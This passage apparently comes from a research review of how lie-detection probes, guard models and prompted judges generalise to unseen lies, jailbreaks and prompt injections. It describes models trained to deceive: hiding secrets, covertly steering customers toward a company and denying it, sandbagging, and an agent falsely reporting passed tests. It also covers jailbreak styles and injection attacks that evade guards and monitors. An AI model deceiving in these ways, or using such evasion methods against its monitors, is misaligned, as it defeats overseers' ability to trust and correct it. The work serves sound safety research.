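In a made-up example, a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 57 of the 60 and only 2 of the other 40. The researchers can verify only the 60, so they report that the judge catches 95% of lies, when the true figure is 59%. Cooney and colleagues discard unverified cases like the other 40. Labeling them honest would be worse, because correct detections would count as false alarms.

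Even a detector that doesn't read the reasoning is subject to this bias if lies that show up in the reasoning are also easier to detect in other ways. Cooney and colleagues suspect they may be. For instance, when a model has just written out its secret, its activations during the answer may still reflect those words. Removing the reasoning before running a probe, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, deals with that problem, but the test set still contains only lies that the model wrote about in its reasoning.

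Some other sources of evidence have the same weakness. If an AI agent sees a test fail and then reports that it passed, researchers can label the report as false without reading the agent's reasoning, but anyone who reads the transcript can see the lie. Evidence from training works for less visible lies, although researchers still have to check that the model absorbed the intended belief.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations on questions it could answer with those on questions nobody could answer, adding the same scripted denial each time. They then used the difference to detect lies by an earlier Llama organism with a gender secret. To check what the probe was responding to, they tested it on both the organism's activations and the original Llama model's activations on the same transcripts. The AUROC was 0.861 for the organism and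 0.629 for the original model, so most of the signal came from the organism rather than the text. The result is fragile because directions picked at random reached up to 0.824 on the same data, and the method scored 0.440 on a Mistral organism.

### A contest with hidden test sets

Having one group write the lies and another build the detectors can make the tests harder. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) did this in a contest run with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers study large models remotely. Nine independent teams prepared lies in advance, and the organisers ranked detectors by their average AUROC on datasets the contestants hadn't seen. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the call for those datasets, asked for lies that current methods would struggle to detect. It also asked the teams to explain how they would verify their labels, so the circularity remained.

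EleutherAI competed against 18 other teams and led the public leaderboards for most of the month. Its main detector used a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B, that answered the question itself, broke the suspect model's reply into claims and decided whether the reply was deceptive. The judge alone averaged an AUROC of 0.926 on the public validation data. Adding signals from the suspect model, including its own verdict on the transcript, raised this only to 0.945. A version of the Did-You-Lie probe averaged 0.565.

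EleutherAI's explanation is that most of the lies were false claims about familiar facts. In the practice data, for example, one model generates the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water, not a country. A judge model can use geographic knowledge to catch this without learning anything about what the other model believes.

Judges can do this even when the reply contains no information. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing. Three judges separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the judge model could answer the question itself was a better guide, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much of the same text, so a judge can use its own knowledge to guess what another model knows. This wouldn't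 help with secrets that only one model has. EleutherAI also notes that the contest's definition of a lie doesn't cover an agent that misleads people by leaving things out or giving a distorted account of its work.

Al Zami and colleagues report that, on the hidden datasets, the winning detector with access to model internals used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. Their own detector averaged only 0.657 on the eight datasets they could use. An ordinary probe trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty averaged 0.784 on the same eight, which would have placed it fifth of 30. Training on a known kind of lie therefore helped with unfamiliar ones, but not reliably. When EleutherAI ran five of its own probes on a wide range of lies, every probe scored below chance on at least one dataset.

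### The weak hope and the strong hope

How much this unreliability matters depends on what people want from a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among many for auditing models, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. One such claim would be that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control.

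The weak hope requires much less. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal and would lie about it. Suppose also that the detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, like the Did-You-Lie probe on the organisms, and flags 1% of honest answers, so it catches 31% of lies. If it flags the model's denial, the chance of a hidden goal rises from 20% to 89%, which is a good reason to investigate. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 15%. To get below 5%, the detector would have to catch about 80% of the lies this model might tell. Asking more questions might not help, because a detector that misses one denial is likely to miss similar ones.

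Even the 89% depends on false alarms staying at 1% on the auditor's questions. The strong hope also requires a known detection rate for lies that may be unlike any in the test set. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach but the weak hope is plausible. They add that a model might recognise that it is being tested and lie more obviously than it would in normal use, and that they did not train any models to evade the detectors.

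It would be useful to detect harmful goals as well as harmful actions, because a single harmful action may be a one-time mistake, while evidence of a harmful goal would suggest that the model will try again. The most dangerous plans may also require a model to keep its goal in mind across many situations, where a detector of beliefs could find it. But a model can cause harm without knowing that it has a bad goal, and then even a perfect lie detector would find nothing.

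A model's belief may also depend on the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their new organism to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with users on a free plan. With business customers, their probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the same denials, no better than chance, perhaps because the model doesn't believe it has the goal in that setting. If so, an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have no lie to detect.

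## Experiments on unseen harmful requests and jailbreaks

Harmful requests are easier to label than lies, because a reviewer can usually tell what a user wants from the text alone, without knowing what a model believes. A harmful request can be new to a detector in several ways. The topic may be new, as when a guard model trained on weapons and fraud first gets a request for help with gambling. The style may be new, as when someone uses a new jailbreak to disguise a familiar request. The source may also be new, as when an AI agent working for a user reads an email with instructions hidden in it, which security researchers call an indirect prompt injection. Most held-out tests leave a whole dataset out of training, which can change the topic, the style and the ordinary phrasing of the prompts at once.

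### When phrasing decides the verdict

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained each probe on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested it on other datasets. On unused prompts from the training datasets, the probes were right at least 98.8% of the time, across seven models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. On HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests, they caught between 0% and 30.5%. Probes on larger models didn't do better. After training on BeaverTailsEval, the probe caught 29% of HarmBench with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 13% with the 70-billion-parameter version.

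A badly placed threshold, like the one on Cooney and colleagues' lie probe, can't be the whole explanation, because in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the prompts in Dolly, a second collection of harmless everyday requests, than of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

The cause may simply be grammar. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while most of Alpaca's harmless prompts are commands. A probe can separate these two sets by classifying questions as harmful and commands as harmless, but it will then misclassify harmful commands, which make up most of HarmBench.

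Several experiments in the same paper suggest that the probes did rely on something like this. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%, when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Word counts are therefore enough to pass the ordinary test, though this doesn't show that the probes use them. To investigate further, the team asked GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious, which is an accuracy of only 8% to 37%.

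GPT-4o then paraphrased some of the rewritten prompts, keeping their harmless meaning, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes' classifications must therefore have depended on phrasing, though which features of the phrasing mattered is less clear. Some rewrites may have read oddly, since the instructions to GPT-4o suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A language model also wrote most of Alpaca, so GPT-4o's paraphrases may just have looked more like the harmless training prompts. Such a probe should also miss a harmful request in unfamiliar phrasing, which could explain the collapse on HarmBench without any new kind of harm.

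Reading a different layer or using a different classifier didn't solve the problem. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether each prompt was harmful, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of HarmBench and nearly all the harmless prompts. The models could evidently make the distinction, but the probes could fit their training data without using it.

Probes can also flag harmless requests about dangerous topics. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested this with 450 pairs of requests that share a topic and a similar form, only one of which is harmful. For example, one request might ask how to deploy a piece of malware and the other how to analyse it after an attack. For five models, probes trained on Alpaca and the harmful prompts in AdvBench had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the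 main set of 70 pairs. With thresholds carried over from the original data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of their harmless partners.

Even with new thresholds chosen on some of the pairs, the average error rate on the rest was 23% to 33%. Other types of classifier trained on the same data had fewer false alarms but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. Training on labelled pairs restored the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried it. This is a good reason to collect harmless examples that are as close as possible to the harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues did this for cyberattacks, using questions about past security breaches and long conversations that resemble the start of an attack but never become one.

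### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Using a single dataset for each class makes shortcuts unusually easy to learn. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used much more varied data, with about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions, attempts to extract a password, and harmless text such as emails from Enron. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17. For each of these, Fomin trained a probe on the other 16 and tested it on the one left out.

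With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where the test and training prompts come from the same datasets, and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, this gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. More varied training therefore doesn't remove the problem, but the probes kept much of their ability to rank prompts.

Results varied widely around the average. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where the instruction is hidden in the output of a software tool, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. A probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. Part of the overall drop may come from pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes, because those scores may not be on the same scale. For example, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. But the probes also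 ranked prompts unreliably within single datasets, with AUROCs from 0.655 to 0.994 on the six datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts.

Fomin's overall figures can't be compared directly with Wang and colleagues'. Fomin reports a fall to an AUROC of 0.912, which measures ranking over many datasets, while Wang and colleagues report a fall to 30% or less, which is the share of one harmful dataset caught at a fixed threshold. The nearest match is HarmBench on Llama-3.1-8B, where Wang and colleagues' probes caught 29% or 7.5%, depending on the training set, and Fomin's caught 42.8%. Broader training may explain the difference, since Fomin's probe also trained on AdvBench, which resembles HarmBench. But the choice of token has as large an effect. When Fomin read the activations at the very end of the prompt instead of at the end of the user's message, recall on HarmBench rose to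 65%, while recall on one set of email attacks fell from 71% to 29%.

#### Looking for the shortcut

Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so a probe that can recognise the source of a prompt from one of these datasets can also infer its label. To test how easily the source can be recognised, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the model's activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It reached 96.6% using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. These results show that the probes could have used the source of a prompt, but they don't show whether the probes did so.

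Fomin therefore devised a measure called retention to find features whose importance depends on a single dataset. Fomin retrained the detector with each dataset left out in turn, and divided each feature's new weight by its weight after training on everything. The smallest of these ratios is the feature's retention. For example, a feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to as low as 0.06 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.03. Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B. Llama's share depends heavily on the cut-off, falling from 28% to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7.

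A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. Nearly all the password-extraction attempts came from one dataset, Mosscap, so a feature that correctly recognised these attempts would lose most of its weight when Mosscap was left out. Mosscap also accounted for more of the supposed shortcuts than any other dataset named in the paper.

Fomin then tried seven ways to make the probes less dependent on the source of the prompts.

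| Fix | Change in overall held-out score, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give more weight to prompts from small datasets | −1.0 |
| The same, less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balance the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
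| Remove the 22 shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

The most informative experiment tried to remove the 16 directions that identify datasets. Removing 16 random directions instead changed the score by only 0.02 points, so the dataset directions must also help to identify attacks. Removing the dataset directions raised recall by 21 points on the email attacks and lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent. If a prompt's source and its harmfulness share directions in the activations, a developer can't simply delete the information about source and keep the information about harmfulness.

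Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe lowered its average AUROC only from 0.867 to 0.866 on the datasets with both kinds of prompt. If these features alone had caused the gap, removing them should have narrowed it. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information and make up for the loss. But the result would look the same if the 14 features had little to do with the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they cause it.

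#### Leaving out a whole type of attack

Leaving out one dataset often leaves similar attacks in the training data. An appendix to Fomin's paper comes closer to testing detectors on a new kind of failure by leaving out every dataset in a category at once. The table shows accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Category tested | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
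| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Hidden instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The large drop was on direct harmful requests, the plainest attacks. A probe trained on jailbreaks, hidden instructions and password theft, but not on the two collections of direct requests, missed more than half of them. It may have learned to recognise disguises rather than the harm itself, although a lower threshold might catch some of the requests it missed.

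The jailbreak result is weaker evidence than it would be if jailbreaks had been entirely absent from training. They probably weren't, because some of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks and seem to have stayed in the training data. For hidden instructions, accuracy was already low with only one dataset missing. Detection of the email attacks improved by 9.9 points when the other two hidden-instruction datasets were also removed, which suggests that the probe had learned something misleading from those two. In general, results varied more between datasets in the same category than between categories. For instance, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, though both are collections of direct harmful requests.

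Probes on newer models may do somewhat better. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) again left out one dataset at a time. Some probes on Qwen3.5-9B had an AUROC of about 0.95 even without an added instruction to classify the input. On other models, adding that instruction raised the average by up to about four points. They scored every harmful dataset against the same pool of harmless prompts, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier 0.912 either.

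### Instructions hidden in documents

A detector can also pass a held-out test by relying on a shortcut that appears in both the training and test data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found this in probes that monitor AI agents. The paper used AgentDojo, a simulation in which an agent handles banking, office work, Slack messages or travel bookings, and an attacker may have planted instructions, called injections, in the files and messages it reads. In the usual test, the positive examples are the moments just after the agent has read an injection, and the negative examples are other moments in the same conversations. The two groups therefore also differ in their position in the conversation and in the length of the text just before them.

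A classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation, such as the step count and the length of the latest document, had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 without using the agent's activations. On applications not in its training data, it scored 0.91 to 0.96. A score in this range therefore does not prove that a probe can detect injections, even in a new application.

To remove the shortcut, Kale and Vishwanath paired each attack with the same moment in the same task without an injection. They also replaced attacks with harmless text, either in the attack's own formatting or as an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then added some of these matched harmless examples to the training data and trained a new probe. The table gives the median results for six models on applications that weren't in the training data, at the default threshold.

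| Material | Flagged by the usual probe | Flagged by a new classifier on the usual data | Flagged by the new classifier with matched examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 95% | 89% | 58% |

The matched examples removed most false alarms, even on harmless instructions to people, which weren't in the training data. But the probe also caught far fewer attacks written as plain text. The AUROC for separating real attacks from the same moments without an injection rose from 0.87 with the usual probe to 0.98 in familiar applications, but only from 0.90 to 0.92 in new ones. So the matched examples mostly reduced false alarms, and did much less to help the probe recognise attacks in new applications.

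Counting the misses may overstate how much they matter, because for four of the six models, the agent obeyed far fewer of the attacks that the probe missed than of those it caught. However, the training data included all six templates that AgentDojo uses to present attacks. The experiment therefore tested whether the probe could detect old styles of attack in new settings, which is easier than detecting a new style.

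### Guard models and new styles

A guard model trains on many more examples than these probes, but how well it works can still depend heavily on the type of attack. Fomin ran two of Meta's guards on the same data: Llama Guard 3, which classifies harmful content, and PromptGuard 2, a much smaller classifier for jailbreaks and injections. The last column of the table gives results for the Llama-3.1-8B probe on datasets left out of its training, with its threshold set to match Llama Guard's false-alarm rate.

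| Type of attack | Llama Guard 3 | PromptGuard 2 | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 97.4% | 36.7% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 48.5% | 55.6% |
| Hidden instructions | 27.4% | 37.3% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 15.2% | 100.0% | 54.1% |
| False alarms on harmless prompts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The probe performs the most evenly of the three, but it isn't the best at a stricter threshold. When Fomin raised its threshold to match PromptGuard's 0.4% false alarm rate, it caught only 20.4% of jailbreaks. Llama Guard's fall from 97% to 29% is partly due to what its policy covers. Some jailbreaks and hidden instructions only try to override the model's instructions and don't ask for anything that a policy on harmful content forbids, so a guard that passes them may be applying its policy correctly.

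A small experiment by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, avoids this problem by keeping the harmful request fixed and changing only its style. They took 100 unsafe prompts in ordinary English, of which an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard blocked 72. They then disguised each prompt in three ways. Llama Guard blocked 50% of the prompts wrapped in a template of other instructions, 20% of those embedded in computer code and 12% of those converted to an encoded form. With 100 prompts per style, these percentages are uncertain by up to about ten points either way, but the falls are much larger than that. The experiment didn't include harmless requests in the same disguises, so it can't show whether a guard that blocked more of these prompts would be recognising the harm or just the disguise. (The paper's main proposal is a guard that updates itself when it meets unfamiliar prompts.)

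#### Freshly written prompts

Public attack collections are also weak tests because a guard's developers may have trained on them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average F1 of 90.0 for its 8-billion-parameter guard on public English prompts. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and runs from 0 to 100 here. The average uses the better score from the guard's two strictness settings on each benchmark, so it slightly overstates the guard's performance.

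*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts present a request as business or academic research. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 41.5%.

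The public set includes 500 harmless prompts and the new set only ten, so overall accuracy doesn't measure the same thing in both. The paper's totals make it possible to correct for this. They imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so the drop isn't caused by the different mixtures. (Some of the paper's counts disagree with each other, though. It lists 500 prompts from one jailbreak collection in one place and 401 in another.)

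A more serious concern is that some of the new prompts may not be harmful. One of Young's examples is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which a security trainee might well ask. Another comes from someone who claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into a company's supplier database. Many guards would pass these prompts because their policies allow them, not because the style is unfamiliar. A small drop also doesn't necessarily show that a guard generalises well. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, which Young presents as the best generalisation of the ten, but it also flagged 34% of harmless prompts, and a guard that flags so many will catch some new attacks by accident.

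### New topics compared with new styles

The most direct comparison between new topics and new styles comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security firm that sells a guard. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six threats that got past the firm's guard between April and June 2026, three of them new styles and three new topics. The team built a test set for each threat, mostly from real customer traffic in Chinese and English. They then ran the guard that was in use before the threats appeared, along with eight open models. The table gives F1 scores for Sangfor's guard and three of the open models.

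| Threat | What is new | Sangfor's guard | Qwen3Guard-8B | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | Style | 73 | 93 | 89 | 59 |
| Role-play | Style | 84 | 86 | 86 | 68 |
| Mathematical notation | Style | 58 | 78 | 78 | 52 |
| False claims about national territory | Topic | 22 | 21 | 11 | 1 |
| False claims that could cause injury | Topic | 61 | 55 | 89 | 67 |
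| Help with gambling | Topic | 52 | 63 | 84 | 29 |

New topics look harder than new styles, but much of the difference comes from the first topic. Whether a claim about national territory is harmful misinformation depends on whose policy the guard enforces, and a guard can't infer a policy it hasn't been given. On the other two topics, YuFeng-XGuard did about as well as it did on the styles. Llama Guard's low scores are partly due to it working mainly in English, as Ming and colleagues note.

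F1 also doesn't show whether a guard's errors are mostly missed harmful requests or flagged harmless ones. On role-play, Sangfor's guard caught 97% of the harmful requests but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. Together with its F1 of 84, these rates imply that about two thirds of the role-play prompts were harmful. Flagging every prompt would then have given an F1 of about 80, so the guard's 84 and the two scores of 86 were only slightly higher. On gambling, the same guard erred the other way, missing 57% of the harmful requests and flagging 18% of the harmless ones.

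This contrast makes sense if guards respond to surface features. An unusual style would look suspicious, so the guard would block harmless users along with attackers, while a new topic in ordinary language would look like normal traffic and get through. But an unusual style doesn't always lead to blocking. Llama Guard let through most of the disguised prompts in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The six threats were chosen because Sangfor's guard had missed them, so that guard's scores overstate how often it would fail on a typical new threat.

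### The wording of a judge's instructions

A prompted judge can't overfit to labelled failures because it isn't trained on any, but someone still has to describe the failure to it. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of the judge's instructions and tested each on the same 10,054 prompts, a mix of hidden instructions and harmless text.

| Instructions to the judge | Hidden instructions caught | False alarms |
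|---|---|---|
| General question about safety | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions hidden instructions by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Asks the model to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the failure for the judge doubled the number of attacks it caught and reduced false alarms, which is good evidence that it could use a description. But nobody can name an unseen kind of failure in advance. The last version caught almost all the attacks, but it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so it had mostly become more likely to flag any email. Fomin's probe caught 68.2% of attacks with 3.4% false alarms, although it had been trained on other datasets of hidden instructions.

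Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger judge may depend less on wording. Llama caught 85.8% of direct harmful requests when given the general question in Fomin's main comparison. The result of a single test of a judge can therefore depend as much on the instructions as on the model.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can change their jailbreaks in response to the detector, but the prompts in a held-out dataset are fixed. Suppose a guard catches 90% of prompts in an unseen style. An attacker who makes 20 attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of success, has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Fomin states that leaving out datasets measures only how a detector handles a fixed change in the data, and cites 2025 work in which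 Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks.

Even when a test includes an active attacker, the result depends on which attacker it uses, so testing only one attack can make a detector look stronger than it is. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a 2026 paper on combining several defences, ran two automated attacks against an 8-billion-parameter guard, with 300 attempts each. A genetic search, which repeatedly alters and selects prompts, beat the guard in 3% of attempts. An attack driven by a language model succeeded in 19%, although it typically tried only 24 candidate prompts for each harmful behaviour, while the genetic search tried 720. Of the 64 attempts in which at least one attack beat the guard, both succeeded in only three.

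## Evidence from inside the model on whether failures share a signal

A probe can miss a new kind of failure because the model's activations contain no sign of it, or because they contain one that the probe doesn't use. Better training of the probe could fix only the second problem. To tell the two apart, researchers train another probe on labelled examples of the new kind. If the new probe does well, the information was there and the first probe missed it. If it does badly, the information may be absent, or it may be in a layer or form that the new probe can't read.

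Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found what look like examples of both a missed signal and an absent one in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on true and false claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", then tested it on lists of five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the first probe had missed a signal that was present. When the prompt asked whether a three-step sum was correct, even a probe trained on such sums reached only 0.59. The model may never have computed the answer, in which case no probe could find it.

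### Directions and subspaces

A direction in activation space is a list of weights, one for each number in the activations. The score along a direction is the weighted sum that a linear probe computes. In a made-up example, a model represents each statement about a city and a country with two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it's false. The second is 3 if the city and country are closely associated and −3 if they aren't.

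| Statement | Activations | Score along (1, 3) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

A simple way to train a probe is to take the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Trained on only the first two rows, the probe has the direction (1, 3) and ranks the two negated statements in the wrong order. The activations still contain the truth, because the first number alone separates all four statements correctly. Trained on all four rows, the probe has the direction (1, 0), because the associations cancel out.

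A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions at each layer, and a researcher might train a probe within a subspace of only 100. In the example, a probe that could use only the first number would have learned to detect truth even from the first two rows. The choice of subspace can therefore determine whether a probe transfers.

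### The case for a shared signal

The example is based on a distinction between truth and close association in Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, who found early evidence that language models have a general truth direction. They gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the two larger models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words. The probes weren't just recognising plausible text. A probe trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tended to be improbable. (After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France.)

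Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use this direction. They added it to a model's activations while the model labeled Spanish translations as true or false. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treats false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, adding a direction learned from number comparisons to false statements scored 0.66. Subtracting it from true statements scored 1.03 on the equivalent scale for shifting them toward false.

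However, a direction learned from likely text also had a large effect on the 13-billion-parameter model, at 0.70 and 0.54. This may be because truth and likelihood almost coincide in the Spanish data, but the result still means that a direction can change a model's answers about truth without representing truth.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained on more than 40 datasets and concluded that a universal boundary between correct and incorrect outputs may exist. Even a perfect boundary of this kind would miss some deception, because models can mislead with true statements, as Berger showed.

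*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) gives a reason to expect a signal of deception itself. A model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But to deceive only when it won't be caught, or to invent plausible excuses for suspicious behaviour, it probably has to keep track of the truth it is hiding. A probe could then detect a lie that leaves no evidence in the text. For example, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and to deny doing so unless it received a password.

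This is a good argument that elaborate deception leaves some trace, but different kinds of deception could leave different traces. The FAR.AI team accepts that a probe can pick out the wrong representation and generalise badly. It adds that generalisation may be harder for probes than for prompted judges, which can use their broad knowledge of the world.

A harmful model may also have no deceptive intent to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tested two versions of Gemma 3 4B, both fine-tuned to be hostile in certain situations. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged one version 100% of the time, the other 0%, and the unmodified model 38%. The second version may be what the title calls a "fanatic", a model whose words match its aims. A probe trained on that model's own hostility might still find a signal, so the result doesn't prove that none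 exists.

### The negation objection

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that truth probes can fail on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's detector, a small neural network that reads a language model's activations, using a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. After training on statements about other subjects, it correctly classified 82.6% of scientific statements as true or false, but only 40.8% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 52.6%.

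Their wider objection, which doesn't depend on negation, is that researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence. Among those statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to check online. A probe that learned one of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests, but it might fail on statements that people can't check for themselves, where they most need a detector.

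Marks and Tegmark replied, in part, that models develop more general representations as they grow. In their 13-billion-parameter model, the directions separating true from false were opposite for affirmative and negated statements in early layers but aligned in later ones. Training on statements together with their negations also improved transfer, as it does in the Paris example.

In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed that language models represent truth in a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction for truth in general and another that reverses in negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues then tracked both directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. At layer 7, the reversing direction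 was much stronger than the general one. The two were about equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction was stronger in the middle layers, where the probe also worked well on negated statements.

So negation isn't a fundamental barrier, but the choice of layer doesn't fully explain the original failure. Levinstein and Herrmann read the last layers of their model, where a general truth direction should already have formed. Their older model may not have had one, or their neural network probe may have fitted details that a linear probe would have ignored. Their wider objection still stands, since Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from related properties such as being commonly believed.

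Later work suggests that probes often miss a signal that is present. Von Klinski and colleagues compared an earlier truth probe with a new one built on the same basic training data. On Gemma 4 31B, when true and false answers appeared under the same persona instruction, the earlier probe scored 0.215 and the new one 0.988.

### Finding the part that transfers

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined one failed transfer in detail. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for role-play answers, of which 172 were deceptive and 59 honest. They tested the probes on sandbagging and on two sets of answers about insider trading: reports in which a trader may hide what it did, and its later replies when asked about it directly.

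An ordinary linear probe scored 0.874 on the direct replies, 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then looked for the missing information using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They trained a new probe on labelled sandbagging examples, using only the first 100 components of the role-play activations, and it scored 0.869. Those components therefore contained information about sandbagging that the role-play probe had not detected, even though they were chosen without any sandbagging data.

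Next, they searched for components that would let a probe trained on role-play data transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the score on labelled sandbagging examples. They fitted the probe's weights only to role-play data. With about 14 components, the probe scored 0.832 on sandbagging examples kept out of the search. The same procedure raised the score on the insider-trading reports to 0.929.

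Yoo and Skapars describe these scores as an upper bound because, like the ceiling that Natarajan and colleagues reported, they depend on labels from the target. Without labels, a developer would face about 44 quadrillion ways to choose 14 components from 100. (The bound isn't strict, because adding components one at a time can miss the best set.)

The search may also exaggerate how much role-play and sandbagging have in common. If many components carried information about sandbagging but their role-play weights were unrelated to sandbagging, about half of those weights would still have the right sign by chance. A search with labels could select those components and score well without any shared signal. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the 0.832 comes from this effect.

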